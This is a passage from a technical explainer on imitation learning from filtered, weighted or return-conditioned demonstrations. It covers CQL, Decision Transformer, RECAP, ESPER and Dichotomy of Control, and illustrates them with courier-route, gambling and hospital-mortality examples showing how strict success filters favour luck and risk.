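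Their experiments support this. On a simulated task in which a robot arm clears an obstacle, opens a drawer and grasps an object, CQL succeeded 86% of the time after learning from a noisy expert's recordings, including failures. A clone trained on the same amount of clean expert data succeeded 15% of the time, and filtering the noisy data is unlikely to produce better examples than those. These tasks gave a single reward for success, so CQL can sometimes learn from a late score. But tuning matters a lot. With expert data on the same task, it raised CQL's success rate from 12% to 24%.

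Some newer methods combine the approaches. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning Through State-level Trajectory Stitching* (2025) joins pieces of imperfect demonstrations and clones the result. *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (2025) filters the data first, then applies offline reinforcement learning instead of cloning. Bhargava and colleagues found that CQL performed best with about the top 5% of their simulated-robot data and sometimes got worse as they added weaker recordings, which suggests that filtering first can help.

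### A strict cut is a preference for risk

Suppose couriers can choose between two routes. The main road always takes 50 minutes. A shortcut over a level crossing takes 40 minutes if the barrier is up and 70 if it is down. The barrier is up half the time, so the shortcut averages 55 minutes. The log contains 100 trips by each route, and the average across all 200 is 52.5 minutes.

Keeping the fastest 150 trips leaves all 100 main-road trips and 50 lucky shortcut trips. A clone trained on these takes the main road two-thirds of the time and averages 51.7 minutes, slightly better than copying everyone. Keeping only the fastest 50 trips leaves just the lucky shortcut trips, so the clone always takes the shortcut and averages 55 minutes, which is worse than copying everyone.

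Filtering by a threshold changes an action's probability according to its chance of exceeding the threshold, regardless of its average result. Russo illustrates this with 100 slot-machine arms that pay between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine are volatile, averaging 0.5 with most payouts close to 0 or 1. The last arm is steady and averages 0.9, with payouts that follow a Beta(18, 2) distribution, which has a single peak near 1. The behavior policy pulls all the arms equally often.

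| Filter | Share of pulls kept | Steady arm's share afterwards | Average payout of the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Keep each pull with a probability equal to its payout | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Keep payouts above 0.85 | 26% | 3.1% | 0.512 |
| Keep payouts above 0.99 | 7% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

The second row shows faithful filtering. A threshold of 0.85 gains more than twice as much as faithful filtering, because the steady arm clears it 80% of the time and the others only about a quarter of the time. At 0.99 the order reverses: the steady arm clears the threshold on only 1.5% of pulls, while the most volatile arms clear it on 14%. In this example, keeping less than about the top 12% of the data makes the clone worse than the original policy.

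Choosing what percentage of the data to keep also means choosing how much risk to accept. A company that earned money only from record times might want a risky shortcut, but a company that delivers medicine would not, and it could adopt the same preference without noticing by tightening the filter. A stricter filter also amplifies the effect of raters' biases.

The benchmarks on which strict cuts look good hardly test for this. Bhargava and colleagues note that their simulated tasks are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and no barrier comes down by chance.

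### How strict cuts delete rare situations

Suppose 20 of the 10,000 courier trips contain an emergency, such as a child running into the road. If emergency trips pass the filter as often as other trips, keeping the top-rated 10% leaves two of them on average. But a driver who brakes hard may shift the load, arrive late and get a lower rating. If emergency trips pass only a quarter as often as the rest, the average falls to half a trip, with a 60% chance that none remain.

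Russo shows that filtering affects situations by the same rule as actions, so a situation with a below-average pass rate becomes rarer in the filtered data even if everyone in it drove as well as possible. In the exact theory this does no harm, because the clone learns the right proportions of actions in each situation, however rare the situation is. With only two recordings of a situation, or none, the clone can't learn those proportions, and the van falls back on what it learned from ordinary traffic.

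An average score may hide the loss, because a policy that handles ordinary trips slightly better and emergencies badly can still score higher overall. If more data can be collected, *Physical AI* suggests recording new conditions once repeats of familiar ones stop helping much.

### Cuts within groups, quotas and weights

One remedy is to rank emergencies only against other emergencies and keep the best 10% of each type of trip. This removes the penalty for a hard trip, but it still leaves only two emergencies. The types also have to depend on things outside the driver's control. If some drivers cause emergencies by following too closely, a separate ranking compares them mainly with one another, so their driving is judged by a lower standard.

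The company could go further and set a minimum quota, keeping the best 15 of the 20 emergencies along with the top 10% of everything else. Emergencies would then make up 1.5% of the kept trips, up from 0.2% in the full log, but some of the 15 will show mediocre reactions. Whether a mediocre example is better than none depends on the case, so someone who knows about driving should probably look at all 20.

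The evidence for both remedies is indirect. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains simulated robots partly on recordings made under different physics, such as altered friction. It sorts these recordings into three groups by how well the physics match and keeps 90%, 80% and 70% of the groups, respectively. Dropping the worst-matching group helped slightly in some tests and hurt in others. Keeping only 30%, 20% and 10% was worse in most tests. These results support keeping something from every group. However, the groups differed in how well they matched, not in how rare they were, so the results don't show that a quota saves rare skills.

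Weighting keeps every action in the data but gives better ones more influence. In advantage-weighted regression, each recorded action is weighted in proportion to exp(β × advantage), where β sets the strictness. At β = 0 this is plain cloning, and a very large β comes close to copying only the best actions. With β = 5, an action whose advantage is +0.2 gets a weight of 2.7 and one at −0.2 gets 0.37. Russo places this method in the same family as critic-regularized regression, which takes its value estimates from a separately trained network, the critic. Because the advantage compares an action with others in the same situation, a good reaction to an emergency can get a high weight even if the trip scored badly.

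The risk problem can return if each demonstration is weighted by its own outcome. In the level-crossing example, suppose a trip's weight grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every ten minutes saved, and a 50-minute trip on the main road has a weight of 1. A trip by the shortcut then has a weight of 2.7 if it is lucky and 0.14 if it is unlucky. These average 1.43, so the clone would take the shortcut 59% of the time, even though it is riskier and slower on average. Weighting trips by their route's average time would reduce this to 38%.

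Weighting has had mixed success in experiments. Liu and colleagues found that advantage-weighted regression beat plain cloning on all three of their mixed datasets, scoring 3,214 against 2,100 on Walker2d, though the results varied widely between runs. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on nine simulated-robot datasets, advantage-weighted regression averaged 34.3 and plain cloning averaged 46.4, but the two methods' scores came from different research groups. Kumar and colleagues proved that, when the original behaviour is poor enough, a single round of advantage weighting does worse than several rounds that re-estimate the values each time.

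## Asking the model for a high return instead of deleting low ones

A strict rating cutoff deletes whole trips to remove their bad moments, so the clone also loses the examples of streets and emergencies in those trips. A return-conditioned policy trains on every trip and uses each trip's outcome as a label.

Suppose a delivery driver earns one point for each parcel delivered on time. Engineers label every recorded moment with its return-to-go, the number of points the driver earned from then on. If a driver delivered 80 parcels on time, 50 of them before noon, the label is 80 at the depot and 30 at noon. The network trains on every moment of every trip, learning to predict the driver's action from the situation and the label. When the network is in use, nobody knows yet how the trip will end, so the operator supplies the label. The operator might request 95 at the depot, and once the van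 has delivered 50 parcels on time, the software lowers the request to 45.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a policy does if it has unlimited data and fits them perfectly. Write g for the requested return and P(g | s, a) for the chance that an episode earns exactly g after action a in situation s. The policy is then

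π(a | s, g) = π₀(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Asking the model for a return of g uses the filtering formula, with "the episode earned exactly g" in place of "the episode passed". When asked for 95, the model reproduces what drivers did on the trips that earned 95, so Russo treats return-conditioned models as another form of imitating success.

The difference matters when data are limited. If 50 of 10,000 trips earned 95 points and a filter kept only those, the van would have to learn everything from 50 trips. A return-conditioned network can learn how to park or merge from all 10,000, and needs the 50 only to learn how those trips differ from the rest. But it also has to learn how behaviour varies with the return, which is harder than learning one way to drive.

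### From upside-down reinforcement learning to RvS

Two groups proposed the idea in 2019. Schmidhuber, Srivastava and colleagues called it upside-down reinforcement learning, because it takes rewards as input and produces actions, whereas standard methods predict rewards. Kumar and colleagues called theirs reward-conditioned policies. Their agent gathered its own data by trial and error. It picked a target, acted, labelled each step with what it had actually earned, trained on the stored steps, and set its next target near the best results so far.

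They tried the return and the advantage as labels, and the advantage worked better on all four main test tasks. On a simulated lunar lander it scored 238, compared with about 150 for upside-down reinforcement learning. When they trained on fixed recordings from a mediocre policy, the return label did about as well as plain cloning, while the advantage label beat the average recording. Neither version matched the best reinforcement learning methods of the time. They also found that multiplying the network's internal signals by the label worked better than giving the network the label as another input.

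Decision Transformer, the 2021 model that did well in the comparisons of strict cuts, brought the idea to fixed datasets. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next action from a sequence of recent returns-to-go, situations and actions. Later that year, Emmons and colleagues introduced RvS, short for "reinforcement learning via supervised learning". It uses a much simpler network whose only inputs are the current situation and the average reward still wanted per remaining step. With careful tuning, it matched or beat the transformers.

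### When a request can be trusted

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a limit on how far the average result can fall short of the request. For an episode of H steps, each worth up to one point, the shortfall is at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here ε is the chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, and α is the smallest share, across starting situations, of recordings that earned the requested return. The request must also fall at each step by exactly the reward collected, which software can ensure. An exact policy is optimal if actions always have the same effects, some recordings from every starting situation earned the best possible return, and the operator requests that return.

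The limit loosens quickly as the task becomes more random. In a task of 50 steps where a tenth of the recordings earned the requested return, the shortfall is at most 3 points out of a possible 50 if one step in 10,000 has an unexpected result. If one step in 1,000 does, the limit is 30 points, which guarantees very little, and real traffic is surely less predictable than that.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also constructed tasks to show that the conditions matter. In one, a good action succeeds 99% of the time, but the demonstrators choose it only 1% of the time. Otherwise they choose a bad action that succeeds 1% of the time. Successes then come equally often from both actions, so a policy asked for success picks each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. That is far better than the demonstrators' 2%, but always choosing the good action would give 99%. No other request helps,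 because the only possible returns are success and failure. When returns vary more, asking for an exceptional one can favour gambles, as the strictest cut did at the level crossing.

Even when a task has no randomness, the data may not contain the return the operator wants. In another constructed task, the number of recordings needed grows roughly as 10 to the power H/2, where H is the number of steps in an episode, so a 20-step episode would need about ten billion recordings. Methods that estimate the value of each action avoid this because they need examples of each good step, but not of a whole good episode.

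For the same reason, return-conditioned policies generally cannot join parts of different recordings. Suppose drivers from the north depot sometimes take the ring road but always leave it at the wrong exit, while drivers from the south depot always take the correct exit. Together, these trips show how a van from the north depot could use the ring road successfully. But no trip from the north depot by the ring road ever earned a high return, so asking the policy for a high return does not steer the van onto that road.

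Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that had to reach a goal in the middle of a plane, using recordings of the point wandering at random. When the reward rose steadily as the point approached the goal, return-conditioned policies did well. When they surrounded the goal with a ring of penalties, almost no recording earned a positive return, because a wandering point spent more time in the ring than at the goal, and the return-conditioned policies failed to earn positive returns.

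Offline reinforcement learning did better than the Decision Transformer on most datasets from standard simulated tasks. The Decision Transformer did better on a pen-handling task with only 25 human demonstrations, which were good but not perfect. The reinforcement learning methods improved when given 5,000 expert recordings of the same task. Conditioning on returns therefore seems best suited to small sets of fairly good demonstrations in predictable settings.

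### Asking for more than anyone has achieved

If the best recorded trip earned 95 points and the operator requests 100, the formula divides zero by zero. The van will still act, but its actions depend on how the network extrapolates from its data.

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on nine simulated-robot datasets. They always requested an expert's return, even when the returns in the recordings were far below it. In the table, 100 is the expert's score, and "repaired" means trained with two changes they proposed.

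| Method | Average of nine datasets | HalfCheetah, one mediocre policy | HalfCheetah, from throughout training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RvS | 64.6 | 16.2 | −0.4 |
| RvS, repaired | 76.5 | 42.2 | 40.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 66.7 | 42.5 | 34.5 |
| Decision Transformer, repaired | 71.9 | 41.6 | 36.9 |
| Conservative Q-Learning | 80.6 | 49.1 | 47.3 |

Unrepaired RvS collapsed on the two HalfCheetah datasets shown, while the Decision Transformer remained reliable. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the transformer was ignoring requested returns it could not interpret, since it receives returns and situations as separate items and can pay attention to only some of them. When they merged each return with its situation so that the network could not separate them, the transformer's performance fell quickly on out-of-range requests. So the Decision Transformer is reliable partly because it disregards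 the requested return.

Their first repair, trajectory weighting, trains more often on recordings with high returns. It sorts the recordings into 20 bands by return and draws from each band with a probability proportional to

f / (f + 0.01) × exp(−(best return − band's average return) / κ)

where f is the band's share of the recordings and κ is the gap between the best return and the 90th percentile. A band at the 90th percentile therefore gets about 37% of the weight of one at the top, if both are large. The first factor limits reliance on a few lucky recordings, since it halves the weight of a band that holds only 1% of the data. Low-return recordings still appear in training, but less often.

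Weighting improved RvS's response to high requests within the range of the data, but performance still dropped when requests exceeded the best recorded return. The other repair, conservative regularization, addresses this drop by taking the top 5% of recordings and inflating their labels to at least the best return in the dataset. It then penalises the network if its action under the inflated label differs from the demonstrator's. For the courier van, a request for 100 would then produce driving like that on the best recorded trips.

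The repairs raised RvS's average by 18% and the Decision Transformer's by 8%. Nearly two-thirds of the gain for RvS came from the two datasets in the table where its performance had collapsed. A simpler remedy is to cap the request at the best recorded return, but no single cap suited RvS on every dataset. On one, it did best when asked for 80% of the recorded maximum. Finding the right request for each task requires trying out the policy, which a company working from recordings usually wants to avoid.

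### One policy for many requests

The courier company might also want one policy that can produce either a fast trip or a smooth one, whichever the dispatcher requests. If the couriers in the log had different instructions, such a policy has the averaging problem that Eysenbach and colleagues identified. In the earlier example, a clone of everyone's fast trips was fast 71.4% of the time, while the couriers asked for speed were fast 78% of the time.

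Eysenbach and colleagues proposed a way to remove the averaging. A second network, which is given no label, learns the average behaviour of all the couriers. Dividing the labelled policy by this average shows how much each action raises or lowers the chance of the requested outcome. The final policy multiplies that ratio by how often couriers who had been asked for the same outcome took the action.

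In the example, asking for a fast trip raises the main road's share from 50% to 57.1%, a ratio of 1.143. The ratio for the back road is 0.857. Couriers asked for speed took the main road 90% of the time and the back road 10%. Multiplying these shares by the ratios and rescaling puts the van on the main road 92.3% of the time. It is then fast on 78.5% of trips, slightly more often than the couriers who were trying to be fast. The repair works only if the log records what each courier was asked to do.

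How much this matters depends on the data. On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, the repair improved results by a median of only 3%. The median improvement rose to 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the mix of actions in the same tasks, and to 62% when they skewed the mix of goals. They suspect that the usual benchmarks are accidentally easy because the data are spread almost evenly. A courier log would probably be skewed, since most customers want the same thing. But if every courier pursues the same outcome, there is nothing to average, and exact repeated training leads to the best policy for that outcome.

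### Robots conditioned on advantage

Recent robotics work mostly labels moments with an estimated advantage, so a good decision in a trip that later went wrong can still get a good label.

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, a method called RECAP from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. RECAP trains a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The robot attempts a task many times, and people judge whether each attempt succeeded. During some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control to correct mistakes. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with failure counted as a very large number of steps.

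Suppose this second network predicts at one moment that 100 steps remain, and 50 steps later predicts that 30 remain. The robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so its advantage is +20. If the advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task, the training text for that first moment includes "Advantage: positive". Otherwise it includes "Advantage: negative". In use, the robot always gets the positive label.

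Amin and colleagues tested the method on folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making double espressos on a commercial machine. On espresso and on one of the hardest laundry items, a button-up shirt, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates reached at least 90% on everything except the varied laundry. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts each, without human corrections, increased successes per hour by 50%. Box assembly needed more data, 600 autonomous attempts and 360 corrected ones per round. Its output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

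In a stricter test, a T-shirt counted as correctly folded only if the collar faced up. The robot started from a position where the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time, so changing what raters counted as success was enough to remove a specific habit.

These gains come from new practice data as well as from the labels. To separate the two, Amin and colleagues used advantage-weighted regression to train another policy on the same T-shirt and shorts data. It succeeded reasonably often but worked much more slowly than the policy trained with labels. This is good evidence that labelling works better than weighting, though the weighted policy started from a model whose earlier training had not included advantage labels.

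Other groups soon adopted RECAP and chose their own thresholds. *SOP* (2026) sets a different one for each task because tasks vary in length. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, uses RECAP as a baseline and labels moments above the 70th percentile of advantage as positive. Researchers still have to decide how much data to treat as good, but the rest, 70% in this study, stays in training as negative examples. Outside comparisons are still limited. *RePO-VLA* (2026) compared its method with an open-source reproduction of RECAP because the official code was unavailable, and concluded that the results did not show either method to be better overall.

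Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ALIGN* that the labels can fail either because they are wrong or because the network barely responds to them. They trained robots to stack bowls and hang a key, using 100 ordinary demonstrations of each task and 100 with deliberate mistakes and retries. Each policy then made 30 attempts.

| Training | Bowl stacking | Key hanging |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning ordinary demonstrations | 46.7% | 6.7% |
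| Cloning all demonstrations | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| RECAP-style labels | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| More accurate labels, given as text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| The same labels, fed directly into the action network | 90.0% | 56.7% |

For bowl stacking, the RECAP-style labels marked 71% of the useful moments as positive, compared with 79% for the more accurate labels. Feeding the label into the part of the network that computes movements added another six successes in 30 attempts for the bowls and five for the key. With so few attempts, the size of each gain is uncertain. The labels also measure progress towards finishing, so a careful pause could count as negative. Wang and colleagues note that deleting the negative moments would also keep successful recoveries, but they do not report the results of doing so. The experiment therefore supports using more accurate labels but does not show that labelling works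 better than deletion.

Physical Intelligence's next model, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), uses several labels at once. It was trained on failed episodes, weak demonstrations and the earlier robots' practice attempts. Each episode has a recorded duration, and annotators score its quality from 1 to 5 and mark segments that contain a mistake. In use, the operator requests quality 5, no mistakes, and a duration that only 15% of recorded episodes beat, which is fast but still within the range of the data.

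This single model performed about as well as the separately trained RECAP models on espresso, laundry and boxes, and completed more laundry and boxes per hour. When Ai and colleagues left out either the labels or the robots' own attempts, results were worse on all of these tasks, mainly in speed. Weak data helped the model when labels described how weak it was.

### Poor behaviour remains available

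A return-conditioned policy learns to reproduce the low-rated trips that a filter would remove from the data. Kumar and colleagues found that their policies' results roughly matched the requested values, though they drew those requests from a distribution weighted towards high values. An operator of π0.7 could presumably request quality 1 and get clumsy work. If the request is missing, a model trained to run without one imitates the full mixture of behaviour in its data. Anyone who can set the request can therefore choose how well the model behaves, so a company would need to protect that setting, a precaution that a filtered clone does not require.

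Conditioning on a high score also doesn't correct a bad score. In the example with cautious, normal and hurried couriers, an exact policy asked for five stars hurries as much as a clone of the five-star trips, and actually succeeds less often than the couriers did. RECAP's score counts success and time, so a quicker fold that strained the fabric would get a positive label unless the raters noticed the damage. RECAP also labels every expert correction as positive. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always correct well, but acknowledge that the quality of corrections varies.

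Keeping the low-rated trips does let the company change its request later. If it asked the same courier policy for a trip that would *not* get five stars, cautious driving would rise to 56% and hurried driving would fall to 11%. The van would then truly succeed 81.1% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a clone trained only on trips that truly succeeded. A clone trained only on five-star trips can't be redirected this way. But the company would first have to discover that its customers were rewarding the wrong driving, which it could not learn from the star ratings alone.

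## Telling skilled demonstrators from lucky ones

Filtering for good outcomes keeps lucky demonstrations as well as skilled ones. Chance affects what happens on the road, what the rater records and which trips a driver gets, and each of these effects distorts the filter differently.

### A gamble that passes for skill

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) reduces the problem to a single choice among three actions. One always earns 1 point, and the other two are gambles that lose points on average. The recorded data come from a policy that chose at random, so each action makes up a third of the episodes.

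Suppose an engineer keeps only the episodes that earned exactly 1 point. Every safe choice passes. So do half the plays of one gamble, which often wins 1 point but averages −2.5 because its losses are large. Two-thirds of the kept episodes are then safe choices and one-third are winning gambles. A clone that chooses in these proportions earns, on average,

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

Every episode in the clone's training data earned 1 point, and always taking the safe action would earn 1 point every time, yet the clone loses points. The data left out the losing half of the gambles, so gambling looked as dependable as the safe action. Paster and colleagues point out that no policy could have produced the kept episodes in the real environment, because no policy that gambles can win every time.

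More data doesn't help. In a sample of 100 episodes, the gamble might by chance make up anywhere from 25% to 40% of the kept episodes. In a sample of 100 million it will make up 33.3%, so the clone only learns the wrong proportion more precisely. Paster and colleagues saw the same thing in a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player merges numbered tiles while new ones appear in random places. A return-conditioned policy did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with 250,000.

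The filter helps a little here. The other gamble seems to average about −5, so a clone of all the data would average about −2.2. Filtering again on the clone's own episodes would help more, because each round doubles the odds of the safe action relative to the remaining gamble. After five rounds, the policy would play safe 97% of the time and average 0.89. But someone would have to bear the gambling losses in every round.

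In other cases the filter makes the imitating policy worse. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compares an action that always yields a reward of 10 with a gamble that has a 1% chance of yielding 100. If demonstrators chose each equally often and the gamble otherwise yielded nothing, a policy cloned from all the episodes would average 5.5. The episodes with the highest return are all winning gambles, so a policy cloned from only those would always gamble and average 1.

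### Whether the criterion is to blame

Russo argues that failures like this last one come from a mismatch between the success criterion and the goal, and that imitating successes is sound when the two agree. In the example, the goal is a high average payout, but the criterion is "paid 100". The criterion that agrees with the goal keeps each episode with a probability proportional to its payout. It keeps a tenth of the safe episodes and 1% of the gambles, since only winning gambles can pass. The safe action then makes up 91% of the kept data, and the clone's average payout is 9.2.

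This answers Yang and colleagues' example well, but it doesn't cover every case. They also tested versions of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' two-action task in which the demonstrators rarely choose the good action. The criterion there is exactly the goal, yet a clone trained on the successes still picks the good action only half the time.

The disagreement is partly about what to compare the clone with. Russo compares it with the people it learned from, and by that standard a faithful filter never does harm. Paster and colleagues and Yang and colleagues compare it with the best available policy, or with the return the operator asked for. A company that needs a van no worse than its drivers can accept Russo's standard, but if it needs the van to prefer a reliable route that few drivers take, it needs a label that doesn't depend on luck.

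### Labels that leave out luck

Suppose two couriers take the shortcut over the level crossing, and one finds the barrier up while the other finds it down. They made the same choice, so a label meant to describe their driving should be the same for both. Paster and colleagues proved that a policy trained on labelled episodes can reliably achieve what a label describes only if the label carries no information about how chance events turned out, beyond what the history of the episode already gives. An episode's own return usually doesn't meet this condition, but the average return over everyone who drove the same way does.

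Their method, ESPER, builds such labels by first sorting the episodes into clusters, using networks with opposing objectives. One network predicts the demonstrator's actions from the cluster, which pushes the clustering to separate different styles of behaviour. Another is trained to predict what happens next in the environment, while the clustering network is trained to make the cluster useless for that prediction. If all the lucky shortcut trips sat in one cluster, knowing the cluster would reveal that the barrier was up, so the training penalises that arrangement. ESPER then computes the average return of each cluster and trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy with these averages as the labels.

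Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer, which uses raw returns, and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), the offline reinforcement learning method from the earlier comparisons. The best possible score on each task is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 (see below) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

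One of the two players in the Connect Four data nearly always makes the best move. The other drops every piece in the rightmost column, trying to get four in a row against an opponent that plays perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block there. The 0.8 figure for the Decision Transformer is probably a misprint. The paper's text gives at most 0.2, which corresponds to winning 60% of games, and a simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24.

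ESPER also followed requests better. In the game 2048, the operator could set its success rate anywhere from 30% to 80%. On nine standard robot datasets with little or no randomness, ESPER averaged 64.2 and the Decision Transformer 62.7, so ESPER's changes did not reduce average performance there. In theory, the two methods become identical when nothing is random, because every episode can have its own cluster.

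The comparison with CQL may favor ESPER, since Paster and colleagues tuned ESPER's clustering for each task but used a library's default implementation of CQL. ESPER also needs a network that can predict the environment reasonably well, and training networks against each other, as ESPER does, can be unstable. On the gambling task, versions of ESPER whose clusters contained more information about chance events performed worse.

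Yang and colleagues found an error in the original proof, which Paster and colleagues then corrected. The corrected guarantee requires a policy that remembers the episode so far. Yang and colleagues also object that ESPER's clustering guards against luck in what happens next but not against luck in the reward itself. They add that two very different styles of driving can have the same average return, so a policy that receives only the average blends them.

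Their own method, Dichotomy of Control, gives the policy a learned summary of the rest of the episode instead of a number. Training requires the summary to have zero mutual information with each future reward and each next situation, given everything up to that point. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another, so the summary can describe the demonstrator's later actions but not their chance results. In use, the software samples many possible summaries, estimates the average return for each, and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues proved that the policy's true average return then matches the estimate if the data reflect the real environment and the networks make no errors.

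With 1,000 recorded plays of the two-action task, Dichotomy of Control came close to the best result, however rarely the demonstrators had chosen the better action. In a simulated walk across slippery ice, where the agent often slides sideways, the method had little advantage over the Decision Transformer when the recordings were fairly good. When most of the recorded moves were random, Dichotomy of Control still learned a reasonable policy, while the Decision Transformer hardly improved on plain cloning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is still poor at joining good parts of different episodes.

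### Noise in the rating

Luck can also affect the rating after the trip is over. One customer gives four stars for a delivery that another would give five. If these errors have nothing to do with how the courier drove, the filter still favors better couriers, but less strongly. In the earlier example of cautious, normal and hurried couriers, filtering on correct labels for true success raised it from 70% to 76.7%. If a fifth of those labels are wrong at random, filtering raises true success to 74.5%.

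Noise does more damage when a company uses ratings to select people. Suppose drivers' skill follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a single rating adds independent noise of the same size. A driver with a rating of 2 is then most likely someone with a skill of about 1 who was also lucky. The best estimate of skill, measured from the average driver, is

average rating × skill variance / (skill variance + noise variance / n)

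where n is the number of ratings. With one rating the fraction is one half, and with nine it is 0.9. Statisticians call this shrinkage towards the average regression to the mean.

| Top 10% of drivers, chosen by | Their average rating | Their average skill | Share truly in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating each | 2.48 | 1.24 | 47% |
| Nine ratings each | 1.85 | 1.66 | 78% |
| Perfect knowledge | 1.75 | 1.75 | 100% |

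Drivers chosen on one rating look far better than those chosen on nine but are less skilled. If the company rated the first group again, their new ratings would average 1.24. A second round of ratings is therefore a cheap way to find out how much of the selection was luck.

A stricter cutoff widens the gap between the selected drivers' ratings and their skill. The top 1% by one rating have an average rating of 3.77 and an average skill of 1.88. Their average skill is still higher than that of the top 10% by nine ratings, but there are only a tenth as many drivers to learn from.

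Luck also obscures skill in pass rates. Suppose the average courier gets five stars on 70% of trips, and couriers' true rates differ with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Over 20 trips, chance typically moves a courier's observed rate by about 10 points, twice the spread in true rates. If a courier gets five stars on 16 of 20 trips, or 80%, the best estimate of their true rate is only about 72%. It takes 84 trips for luck and skill to contribute equally to the variation in observed rates, and about 750 for luck's share to fall to a tenth. Crashes are so rare that no realistic number of trips would be enough to rank drivers by crash rate.

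Couriers with few trips are also overrepresented at both the top and bottom of a ranking. An average courier has an 11% chance of getting five stars on at least 17 of 20 trips, but practically no chance of reaching that 85% over 500 trips. If the company chose every courier at 85% or above, it would include newcomers who had been lucky for a couple of weeks. Hospital rankings have the same weakness. Pitocco and Sexton, in *Measuring Hospital Performance Using Mortality Rates*, point out that the standard risk-adjusted death rate ignores how many patients a hospital treats, so it means little without a confidence interval, a range that shows the uncertainty. They also warn that the public and others unfamiliar with such statistics may misread the results.

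### Easy cases make good records

Averaging over many trips removes luck that varies from trip to trip, but not a lasting advantage. A courier who always gets the quiet suburb will look good after 20 trips, and that record will seem even more reliable after 2,000.

Medicine has argued about this since the nineteenth century. In 1863, Florence Nightingale published figures showing higher death rates in London hospitals than in provincial ones. Iezzoni's *Risk adjustment for performance measurement* quotes an anonymous critic who in 1864 called the comparison fallacious because the provincial hospitals treated "apple-cheeked farm-labourers" with rheumatism and sore legs, while the London hospitals treated sickly mechanics from Soho and Southwark. Risk adjustment, the modern answer, estimates the expected number of deaths among a doctor's or hospital's patients, given their condition on arrival,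 and compares it with the actual number.

Suppose Dr Adams treats 90 routine patients and 10 severely ill ones, and Dr Baker treats 20 routine patients and 80 severely ill ones. Across the hospital, 1% of routine patients and 10% of severely ill patients die. With average care, Adams would be expected to lose 1.9 patients and Baker 8.2. Adams actually loses three and Baker six. Adams therefore had 58% more deaths than expected, and Baker had 27% fewer, even though Adams's raw death rate is half of Baker's.

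Even this reversal could be luck. A doctor of average skill with Adams's patients would lose three or more about 30% of the time, and one with Baker's patients would lose six or fewer about as often. Adjustment corrects the comparison but doesn't reduce the noise, so a large number of cases is also needed.

Adjustment also depends on what the hospital records. If a patient with advanced cancer chooses comfort over aggressive treatment, an early death isn't a failure of care, but a model that adjusts only for diagnosis and age will count it as one. Hospitals also commonly credit an entire stay to one doctor, even though many people treated the patient.

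### Do doctors with better results make better demonstrators?

Researchers at Stanford tested this with hospital records from 2010 to 2013. They wanted software to suggest orders, such as tests and drugs, for newly admitted patients by learning from clinicians' past orders. They asked whether it should learn from all clinicians or only from those whose patients did unusually well.

For each of 1,822 clinicians, the researchers compared the number of patients who died within 30 days with the number expected, then scored how unlikely the difference was to arise by chance. These scores put 397 clinicians in a low-mortality group and 110 in a high-mortality group. The researchers then used propensity score matching, which picks patients so that the groups have similar recorded characteristics. This left 1,046 patients seen by low-mortality clinicians, 1,046 seen by high-mortality clinicians,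 and 5,230 seen by clinicians of every kind, called the crowd.

They trained a recommender on each set of patients and tested its suggested orders for six common diagnoses in two ways. One test measured agreement with clinical guidelines, and the other measured agreement with the care of patients who had done better than expected. In the table, random suggestions would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

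| Source of the suggested orders | Agreement with guidelines (range over six diagnoses) | Agreement with care in better-than-expected cases (average) |
|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 0.86–0.91 | 0.91 |
| Low-mortality clinicians | 0.79–0.84 | 0.87 |
| The hospital's hand-written order lists | 0.65–0.77 | 0.78 |

The researchers concluded that learning from everyone is at least as reliable as learning from a group chosen by patient outcomes. They describe the choice as a tradeoff between bias and variance. Experts may be closer to the ideal, but because the group is smaller, estimates of what they do are noisier.

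The crowd recommender was trained on five times as many patients, so its advantage may come from the amount of data rather than the mixture of clinicians. Training it on 1,046 patients drawn at random from the crowd would help separate these explanations. A hospital would face the same trade-off, though, because choosing only the best clinicians always leaves fewer patients to learn from.

The tests may also favour learning from many clinicians over learning from a selected few. Guidelines describe accepted practice, and the habits of many clinicians probably resemble it more closely than the habits of a few. Some patients who did better than expected were lucky, and their care may have been ordinary. Neither test shows whether patients would live longer if doctors followed the recommender's suggestions. The study is therefore good evidence that selecting clinicians by their patients' mortality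 didn't help this recommender reproduce standard care, but weaker evidence about which clinicians give the best care.

### Learning treatment from survivors

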